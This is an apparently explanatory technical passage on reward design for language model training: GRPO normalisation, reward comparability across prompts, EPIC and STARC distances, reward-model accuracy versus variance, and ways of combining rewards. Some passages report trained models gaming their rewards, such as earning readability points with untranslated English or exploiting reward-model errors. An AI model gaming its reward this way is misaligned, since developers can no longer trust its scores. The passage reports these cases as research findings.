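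The division can also distort a model's confidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines training in which a model states the probability of an uncertain event and is rewarded according to the outcome. The division pushes the model towards overconfident predictions, while updates without it are approximately unbiased. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar benefit from removing the division, which raised scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average.

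When the reward depends on the other answers in the group, the division can change where training settles. In one case from *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, a diversity bonus keeps two answers in use. With groups of four, the predicted balance between them is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A model trained with the division reached 0.695.

Removing the division can also make training worse. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. A model trained without the division never learned the format, while one trained with ordinary GRPO, which keeps the division, got the format right 76% of the time.

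*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the most striking failure. Wang trained language models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success. To speed up learning, Wang added a small reward for improvements in how well the model predicted what it would see next. These extra rewards telescope, so they could change an episode's return by at most 0.1, which looked too small to matter.

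In a group where every attempt fails, however, the small reward may be the only thing that varies much. If attempt i has a return of C + λsᵢ, where C is the same for all attempts, sᵢ is its improvement in prediction and λ is the size of the extra reward, then its advantage is

(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the improvements. The coefficient λ has disappeared, so making the reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect until some other source of variation becomes comparable. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and success fell to 1% or less every time. In the typical collapse, the model became almost perfect at predicting what it would see and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division brought success back to the level without the extra reward.

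Ng and colleagues' guarantee didn't apply to these runs, although the extra reward resembled potential shaping. The guarantee requires a potential that depends only on the state, but Wang's potential depended on the model's own predictions, which the model could change. The guarantee also concerns returns, whereas GRPO trains on advantages, in which a reward difference of 0.01 can count as much as a difference of 10.

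## Comparing reward functions and reward models

People who work with reward models often say things like "this answer scored 3.1 and that one 2.0" or "our model earns more reward than theirs". Whether these claims survive rescaling depends on which prompts the answers respond to and which reward model scored them.

Developers usually train a reward model by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. For a prompt x and answers y and z, the Bradley–Terry formula is

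P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, z)))).

If the answers with rewards of 3.1 and 2.0 respond to the same prompt, the reward model predicts that people like those who supplied the training data would prefer the first answer 75% of the time, because the gap of 1.1 corresponds to odds of e^1.1, or about 3 to 1. The claim that the first answer is "55% better" doesn't survive, because adding 10 to both rewards leaves the odds unchanged but reduces the percentage difference to 9%.

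Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every gap, and so every prediction, unchanged. There is no other freedom. Suppose two reward functions, r and r′, predict the same odds for every pair of answers. Their gaps must then be equal, so for any fixed answer z,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + [r′(x, z) − r(x, z)].

The part in brackets is the same for every answer y, so it is a constant for the prompt. The table shows two sets of rewards that fit the same preferences equally well.

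| Prompt | Answer | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | A | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Write a poem | B | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Prove a theorem | C | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Prove a theorem | D | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both sets of scores predict that people prefer A to B 75% of the time and C to D 88% of the time. But A scores higher than C in the first set and lower in the second. A trained reward model has to give particular scores, and the preferences don't determine which of these sets it gives.

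Comparing rewards across prompts therefore requires more evidence or a further assumption. Skalse and colleagues consider people who also compare episodes with different starting states, which play the same role as prompts. Those comparisons leave only one constant undetermined for the whole reward function. Developers can also choose an anchor, for example by setting the average reward of the starting model's answers to zero on every prompt. A reward of 1 then means "one unit better than that model's average answer to this prompt", but it doesn't show whether the model's average poem is as good as its average proof.

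Rewards from two different reward models are never directly comparable, because each model has its own constants. If one model gives an answer 3.1 and another gives the same answer 2.0, we can't conclude that the second is stricter. The gap between two answers' rewards may also mean something different in each model. A reward model trained on careful people's choices will tend to have larger gaps than one trained on careless people's, because careful people disagree less about which answer is better.

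### If the logistic curve is wrong

The size of a gap also depends on the assumed link function. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and C to D 99.9% of the time. The second gap is 6.3 times the first under the logistic curve, but 4.6 times under Thurstone's normal curve. The second gap is larger under both curves, and it would be larger under any other increasing curve applied to every pair.

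Even that comparison fails if the curve differs between prompts. People may agree almost unanimously on the better of two answers to a sum but split 75 to 25 over two poems because arithmetic is easier to judge, even if the gap in quality is no larger for the sum. In that case, only the order of the answers to each prompt is meaningful.

We have good reason to doubt that one exact curve fits everyone. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results on noisy comparisons depend heavily on the precise form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Skalse and Abate, who study methods that infer people's aims from their behaviour, note that human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard simple models.

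### Averages and cut-offs

"Our model earns more reward than theirs" usually refers to average reward over many prompts. If both language models answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores the answers, each prompt's constant shifts both averages equally, so the difference between them does not change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models this way, sampling ten answers to each prompt in a fixed set. If the prompts differ, one model may lead only because its prompts have higher constants. A training curve can rise for the same reason when later batches contain different prompts.

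If we average over the same prompts, we still treat one unit of reward as equally valuable on each. Suppose our model leads by 3 on one prompt and trails by 0.5 on each of three others. It leads by 0.375 on average but loses on three of the four prompts. If we convert the gaps to predicted preferences, people would choose our model's answer 52% of the time. The number of prompts won is the safest of the three figures because it doesn't change under any increasing transformation of the rewards, even a different one for each prompt.

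Developers also use reward models to filter training data, often by keeping every answer above a single cut-off. In the table, a cut-off of 2.2 keeps A and C under the first set of rewards but only C under the second, so it selects prompts as well as answers. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the best answers to each prompt or, as long as the logistic curve holds, by keeping pairs of answers whose rewards differ by more than a set amount. A single cut-off is defensible if people graded all the answers on one scale and the reward model learned to predict those grades.

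### EPIC

For an agent that acts over many steps, a comparison of reward functions should also ignore potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. If one reward function were subtracted from another, these harmless changes would show up as real differences.

The usual alternative is to train a policy on each reward function and compare how the policies behave. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad result could come from the training method instead of the reward function. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward function that ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the error doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

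Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the reward functions directly. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here γ is the discount, E means an average, and S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two effects cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

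The second step removes the scale by calculating the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

This invented example has two states, home and shop, and a discount factor of 0.5. The reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends each step, and all four moves count equally.

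| Move | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Adjusted R₁ | Adjusted R₂ | Adjusted R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Home to shop | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Shop to home | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Shop to shop | 0 | 8 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 | 2.5 |

For R₁, the average reward is 2 starting from home, 0 starting from the shop and 1 overall. The first adjusted reward, for staying at home, is therefore 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −1.5.

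R₂ is R₁ doubled and then shaped, with a potential of −16 at the shop. Its adjusted rewards are exactly twice those of R₁, so the EPIC distance between the two is 0, even though their raw rewards have a correlation of −0.52. Both reward functions make it best to keep travelling back and forth. R₃ rewards staying at the shop, and its distance from R₁ is 0.75. Without the adjustment, R₂ would have seemed further from R₁ than R₃ does, at 0.87 against 0.82.

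Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on a simulated agent that has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far each reward function was from the true reward, trained policies on each function, and calculated the policies' returns under the true reward. The last column gives returns after they moved the wall and trained new policies. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return | Return with wall moved |
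|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned reward functions, a small EPIC distance from the true reward accompanied a high return, even with the wall moved. The researchers designed another reward function, "Mirage", to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so the measured distance was tiny even though the resulting policy was almost the worst. Adding expert moves helped to expose the difference, because the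 expert gets around the wall. An EPIC distance therefore only tells us how reward functions differ on the moves used to compute it.

### Impossible moves

EPIC draws states independently, so some of the moves between them are impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Training doesn't include such moves, so a learned reward function may assign them arbitrary values. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's two steps but draws the next states from a model of how the environment works, so the moves are possible or nearly so.

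In a test with a simulated robot arm, a policy trained on a reward function learned by regression earned 82.3, while one trained on a reward function learned from preferences earned 32.8. Measured by EPIC, the preference-based function was slightly closer to the true reward function (0.165) than the regression-based one (0.182), even though it produced the worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences, but those distances give little indication of how much worse the preference-trained policy was.

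DARD needs a good model of the environment, and it assumes the environment will change little after training. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all the actions available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison.

### STARC and the cost of a wrong reward

A distance is more useful if it limits how much can go wrong. The relevant quantity is regret, the return we lose under the true reward by following a policy that another reward function favours. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, construct a family of distances with such a guarantee. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward R₁. If a second reward function R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

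J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. If possible returns run from 0 to 10 and U × d is 0.2, switching from π₁ to π₂ can cost at most 2. Doubling the true reward doubles both sides, so the bound survives.

For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least another positive constant times the product of the same range and distance. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret.

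EPIC also has an upper bound on regret, but it depends on the overall size of the rewards instead of the range of possible returns. When rewards are large but all policies earn nearly the same return, the bound doesn't rule out losing the entire difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could have one in every environment, because regret is always zero in an environment that ignores the agent's actions.

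STARC distances can give a lower bound on worst-case regret because each is defined for a particular environment. They ignore changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. Such changes are harmless only while the outcomes' probabilities stay the same. STARC is therefore the better choice for a known environment, and EPIC is safer when the environment is unknown.

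Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured size the same way. Changing how the STARC distance measured size raised its correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's first step with an unsuitable measure of size lowered the correlation to 0.052.

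Distances that satisfy both STARC bounds agree only up to constant factors, so they can disagree about which of two reward functions is slightly closer to the truth. Ratios between distances are even less reliable. For example, correlations of 0.5 and −1 give EPIC distances of 0.5 and 1, so the second reward function seems twice as far away. The angle between the adjusted rewards is an equally reasonable distance, but it gives 60° and 180°, which makes the second seem three times as far away.

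Estimation can also distort the sizes of distances. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates for a reward with a second target, a random reward and the negative of the true reward were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The researchers expected this order, but 0.90 on its own would have wrongly suggested that the shaped copy was far from the true reward.

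### Comparing a reward function with people's rankings

All these tests used a known true reward, which developers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained in different ways and trusting the largest cluster. But several models trained on the same flawed data could easily form a cluster, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) acknowledges that EPIC can't show whether any of the models is correct. The paper instead uses shaping to turn a learned reward function into an equivalent one that is simpler to inspect. In small grid worlds, this recovered simple rewards from heavily shaped ones. Learned rewards often stayed noisy, which suggests that they contained real errors and not just harmless shaping.

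Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function with a person's ranking of possible behaviours. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

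In their example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a sensible person would rather stay parked. The reward function and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs these four options form, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

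Although the coefficient uses only rankings, it can depend on the gaps between returns. If a crash had a return of −500, the order of the three certain outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would be worth −41 and the coefficient would rise to 1. The coefficient therefore survives every increasing transformation of the returns when people rank only certain outcomes, but only positive affine ones when they also rank gambles. This dependence on gaps is an advantage here because the gamble exposes the mistake in the reward function.

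Shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, it can reverse their order, just as adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt can reverse the order of a poem and a proof written for different prompts.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. Participants picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. This is encouraging, but the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficients came from the task's own scoring rule, so the study didn't test how well the method works with a real expert's judgments.

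The researchers also report a 1.5-fold reduction in mental workload, based on average ratings that fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a 1-to-7 scale. Like other ratios of ratings, this factor depends on where the scale starts, so it is safer to claim only that workload fell.

### Accuracy and variance

Benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench, mostly measure accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Applying an increasing transformation to the rewards doesn't change accuracy, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. Leaderboards can therefore compare reward models whose scores are on different scales.

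An increasing transformation can change how training goes, as squaring the rewards does when there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Accuracy stays the same, so it can't predict the difference. Razin and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Suppose a language model nearly always writes one of three answers to a prompt, with rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and very rarely writes a fourth, with a reward of 10. The rewards may rank the answers perfectly, but the three that the model usually writes have almost the same reward, so training has little difference in reward to learn from.

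Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the rewards for a language model's own answers to a prompt have low variance. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with a very inaccurate one.

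To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate its preferences. The training data for these five combined answers from a public dataset with different shares of answers from the language model that the reward models would later be used to train. A sixth reward model ranked all answers in the same order as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together.

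| Reward model | Accuracy on public answers | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the language model | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True order, less separation | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

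Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's answers. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, gains from the reward models levelled off sooner than gains from the true reward, and the true reward could fall as the language model exploited the reward models' errors.

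Variance doesn't survive rescaling. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. When training with a reward model is slow, multiplying its rewards is a poor remedy, because it also amplifies noise, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation can. In preliminary experiments, it didn't change the trends.

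### Leaderboards of reward models

The best reward model also depends on the language model it will train. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, on several language models, and none was best for all of them. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance on every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not the largest gains in true reward. So even if "our model earns more reward than theirs" is true on a fixed set of prompts, it can be poor evidence that the model's answers are better.

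Even accuracy depends on which answers are used to measure it. Among the five imitations in the table, the one trained only on public answers is the most accurate on public answers and the least accurate on the language model's own answers. Someone choosing a reward model from a leaderboard with a fixed set of answers could easily choose the wrong one if their language model writes differently.

Accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n selection than for training. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. For training, developers also need to know the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its rewards on answers from their own language model, and how the rewards were normalised.

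Combining accuracy and variance into a single score would bring back the problem of unrelated scales. Razin and colleagues found that the plain average of the two correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward, higher than either alone. On that average, the perfectly accurate model with low variance ranks fifth of the six. If the common scale had made all rewards half as large, every variance would be a quarter as large, and that model would rank first. A leaderboard that publishes the two numbers separately avoids this problem, but a short training run with each leading candidate would be more informative than either number.

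## Combining rewards from several goals or people

Developers usually want a model to meet several standards, but most training methods need a single reward. Suppose a judge rates two answers out of 10 for helpfulness and for safety. Answer A gets 2 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, and answer B gets 4 for each. Adding the ratings gives A 7 and B 8, so B leads. If the judge had rated safety out of 30 instead, the safety ratings would be 15 and 12, and A would lead by 17 to 16.

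Weights alone can't remove the dependence on scale, because tripling a reward's weight has the same effect as tripling its numbers. "Safety counts three times as much as helpfulness" means something different if safety is scored from 0 to 10 than if it is scored from 0 to 30.

Multiplying the ratings gives 10 for A and 16 for B in the original units, and 30 and 48 after tripling one scale, so B stays ahead. But multiplying ratings, like taking the geometric mean of benchmark scores, requires scales with a real zero. If the helpfulness scale started at 10 instead of 0, the products would be 60 and 56, and A would lead. Rewards from a Bradley–Terry model have no real zero and are often negative, so multiplying them makes little sense.

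### Fixed weights

Most developers add the rewards with fixed weights, which they find by trial and error. As a baseline for their own method in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9, with the rest on harmlessness. A weight of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n selection and 0.6 for training. Trial and error deals with arbitrary units, since a developer who doubled one reward's values would end up giving that reward a smaller weight. But the resulting weight can't be reused for another pair of reward models. A weighted sum also assumes that a point of harmlessness is always worth the same amount of helpfulness, so a dangerous answer can still score well if it is helpful enough.

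Even when the units are clear, a reward's weight is a poor guide to how the model will behave. In one of the *GDPO* experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters earned one point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Writing short answers is much easier to learn than solving hard problems, so the model learned it even when its weight was halved.

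### Standardising each reward

When developers add several rewards together and then apply GRPO, the reward that varies most influences the advantage most. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

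The effect appeared when a small Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. In one example, the model earned 0.99 for readability by writing a simple English sentence with no Japanese in it.

The proposed remedy is to calculate GRPO's advantage separately for each reward, which standardises it, and then add the advantages. GDPO does the same, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch to keep their size stable. A positive affine transformation of any one reward, such as tripling the unit of the safety reward, then has no effect. The table compares this with GRPO on the summed reward.

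| Task | Measure | Before training | GRPO on the sum | Standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| | Readability score | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| | Wins against the untrained model | 50% | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| AIME problems | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Using tools | Correct | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Coding (Apps) | Tests passed | 28.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
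| | Code with bugs | 32.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The gains are large for translation and AIME, and small for coding. Other developers have adopted GDPO for rewards that are hard to put on one scale. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a learned preference score for images with a checklist for whether the image matches the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. *AesCode* (2026) uses GDPO for seven rewards at once.

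Standardising assumes that one standard deviation of each reward is worth the same, and the standard deviation depends on which answers the model happened to write. In the opening example, a third answer can decide whether A or B gets the higher advantage:

| Third answer (helpfulness, safety) | B's lead in helpfulness, in standard deviations | A's lead in safety, in standard deviations | Higher advantage |
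|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | B |
| 9, 5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | A |

When scores are standardised, a very unsafe third answer shrinks the difference in safety between A and B, and a very helpful one shrinks their difference in helpfulness. Adding a third answer can therefore change which of A and B ranks higher, as it can under the Borda count.

*BalCapRL* (2026) points out that GRPO gives two answers with equal total rewards the same advantage, while standardising each reward before adding them can give the answers different advantages. The paper treats this as preserving information, but it also changes how much one reward counts relative to the other. Developers can still add weights after standardising, as *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) does with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on three pass/fail checks. However, the same weight can have a different effect on different prompts, because the gap between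 a pass and a fail depends on how many answers in the group pass. The gap is 2 standard deviations if half of them pass and 4.1 if only one in sixteen does.

### Adding probabilities of being good enough

Wang and colleagues start from the aim that an answer should be good in every respect. They count an answer as good in some respect if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic curve and r and r_ref are the rewards of the answer and the reference. They take the logarithm of each probability and add:

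combined reward = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref).

Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the two judgments are independent, the sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects.

Suppose one answer beats each reference 90% of the time, and another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the safety reference 99% of the time. Their raw rewards have the same total because each answer's odds multiply to 81. After the transformation, the balanced answer has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, and the other has a 45% chance. With a penalty strength β of 1, training multiplies the balanced answer's probability relative to the other's by 1.8.

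The transformation also reduces the reward for improving answers that are already good. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer ten times as likely with raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely with transformed ones.

Subtracting the reference answer's reward removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the odds of beating the reference set the unit. The relative importance of the goals then depends on the choice of references. Suppose one answer has a 50% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being safe enough, and another has those chances reversed. Both have a 45% chance of being good in both respects. If an easier safety reference multiplies each answer's odds of beating it by 9, these combined chances become 49% and 81%, so the more helpful answer ranks higher. To give helpfulness more importance in training, Wang and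 colleagues raised its reference from the median answer to the 75th percentile. A developer using a weighted sum would have raised the weight on helpfulness instead.

The independence assumption can also fail. If half the judges think an answer is both helpful and safe and the other half think it is neither, the chance that it is good in both respects is 50%, not the 25% given by multiplying the two probabilities.

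In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum at every penalty strength. This held even when the model had barely moved from its starting point and had little chance to exploit errors in the rewards, which suggests that the way of combining them helped in itself. With a single reward, the transformation made the model less likely to use tricks such as writing lists or telling people to see a therapist.

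### Several reward models for one goal

Developers sometimes train several reward models for the same goal and use their average or minimum score, hoping that a language model can't exploit the errors of all of them at once. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that such ensembles do better than single reward models, especially when their members are pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. Language models could still exploit the ensembles, because all the members sometimes made similar errors.

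Ranking answers by their average reward requires the reward models to share a unit, and ranking them by their minimum reward requires a shared zero as well. For example, if answer A gets rewards of 3 and 1 from two models and answer B gets 2 and 2, B has the higher minimum. Adding 2 to all of the second model's rewards for that prompt doesn't change its predictions, but A's rewards become 3 and 3 and B's become 2 and 4, so A now has the higher minimum. Measuring every reward relative to the same reference answer would give the models a shared zero.

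### Limits in place of weights

A developer can set a limit on one goal instead of deciding how much it is worth in terms of another. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) states limits as rates, such as breaking a rule in at most 1% of episodes. Training raises the penalty for breaking the rule while violations exceed the limit and lowers it once they fall below it. A rate is on an absolute scale, so nobody has to choose a unit for it, and doubling the main reward doesn't change which policy is best within the limits.

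Adding the penalties to the reward before applying GRPO would bring back the problem of units. GRPO divides every part by the standard deviation of the total, so raising one penalty also changes the influence of the others. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise each part separately before combining them. In a grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, their method kept to the limits better than the alternatives and did at least as well on the main task.

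Under a limit on how often a policy may break a rule, a violation matters only if it takes the rate over the limit. With a limit of 1%, a policy that breaks the rule 0.9% of the time ranks above one that breaks it 0.1% of the time if the first policy's reward is even slightly higher. This is reasonable when a law or contract sets the limit, but less so when every violation hurts someone.

Another option is to make one reward conditional on another. GDPO first added the points for correctness and length, so a short wrong answer earned 1 point, the same as a long correct one. It then gave the length point only to correct answers, so wrong answers earned 0, long correct ones 1 and short correct ones 2. This ranking holds for any positive weights on the two rewards. With this change, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to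 12.3%.

### Why choices don't make people comparable

A developer who wants both helpfulness and safety can decide how much of one to give up for the other. When the rewards represent different people's preferences, there may be nobody with the authority to decide how to weigh them against each other, and the people's choices don't determine the weights either. Doubling all of Alice's utilities leaves every choice she makes between gambles the same, so we can't tell from her choices whether she prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka (the example is from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*).

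Inferring rewards from noisy choices doesn't make them comparable across people. The gap between two Bradley–Terry rewards measures how consistently someone chooses one option over the other, not how much the result matters to them. Adding these rewards across people would therefore give careful people more influence than careless ones.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that AI researchers who want to add utilities usually appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If everyone's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, society's preferences do too, and society prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Roughly, if society is also indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, its utility can depend only on individual utilities.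 That dependence must be linear because expected utilities for society and for individuals average over probabilities in the same way.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Alice's utilities and halving her weight gives the same sum, so "everyone has equal weight" is meaningless until people's utilities are in comparable units.

### The sum, the worst-off and the product

Two other rules are common. The worst-off rule picks the option whose least satisfied person has the highest utility. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the option with the highest product of gains, each measured from what that person would get if nobody agreed. Suppose Ann and Ben both get 0 if they can't agree, and have three options:

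| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Each rule picks a different option. The next table shows what happens to those choices when the utilities and the fallback change in the same way.

| Change to the utilities | Sum | Worst-off rule | Nash's product |
|---|---|---|---|
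| None | X | Z | Y |
| Double Ben's | Y | Y | Y |
| Add 5 to Ben's | X | Y | Y |
| Count points above 4 as a tenth, for both | Z | Z | Z |

To add Ann's and Ben's rewards, we must be able to compare their gains, so they must share a unit, but each can have a separate zero. The worst-off rule requires comparable reward levels so that we can tell who is worse off, but the sizes of the gaps between levels don't matter. Nash's product requires meaningful gaps for each person and an agreed fallback, but no comparison between people.

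Amartya Sen classified rules by the comparisons they need. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers worked out which rules each kind of comparison supports. They kept Arrow's independence condition and assumed that an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. For the rows below the first, they also assumed that swapping people's names doesn't change the ranking.

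| What we can compare between people | Permitted rescalings | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Increasing or positive affine, different for each person | One person decides everything |
| Gains | One unit for everyone, a separate zero for each person | The sum |
| Levels | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | The worst-off rule |
| Gains and levels | Any positive affine transformation, the same for everyone | The sum and the worst-off rule, among others |

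The first row is Arrow's result with Sen's extension. For the third row, d'Aspremont and Gevers add the condition that people who are indifferent between all the options shouldn't affect the result. They also exclude the opposite rule, which always favours the best-off, and break ties by looking at the next worst-off person.

The second row has a short proof for two people. Suppose one option gives Ann and Ben utilities of (7, 3) and another gives them (6, 4), so both sum to 10. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract 6 from both of Ann's numbers and 3 from both of Ben's, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1). These differ only in who gets the 1, so the options must tie. The same subtraction works for any two options with equal sums, and if the sums differ, the option with the higher sum must rank higher.

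The first row doesn't apply to Nash's product because every comparison includes a third option, the fallback. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that giving everyone the same movable zero wouldn't be enough. If we add 1 to everyone's utilities, double Ann's and triple Ben's, then subtract 1 from everyone's, a utility of u becomes 2u + 1 for Ann and 3u + 2 for Ben. Each step keeps a common zero, but together they move Ann's zero by 1 and Ben's by 2.

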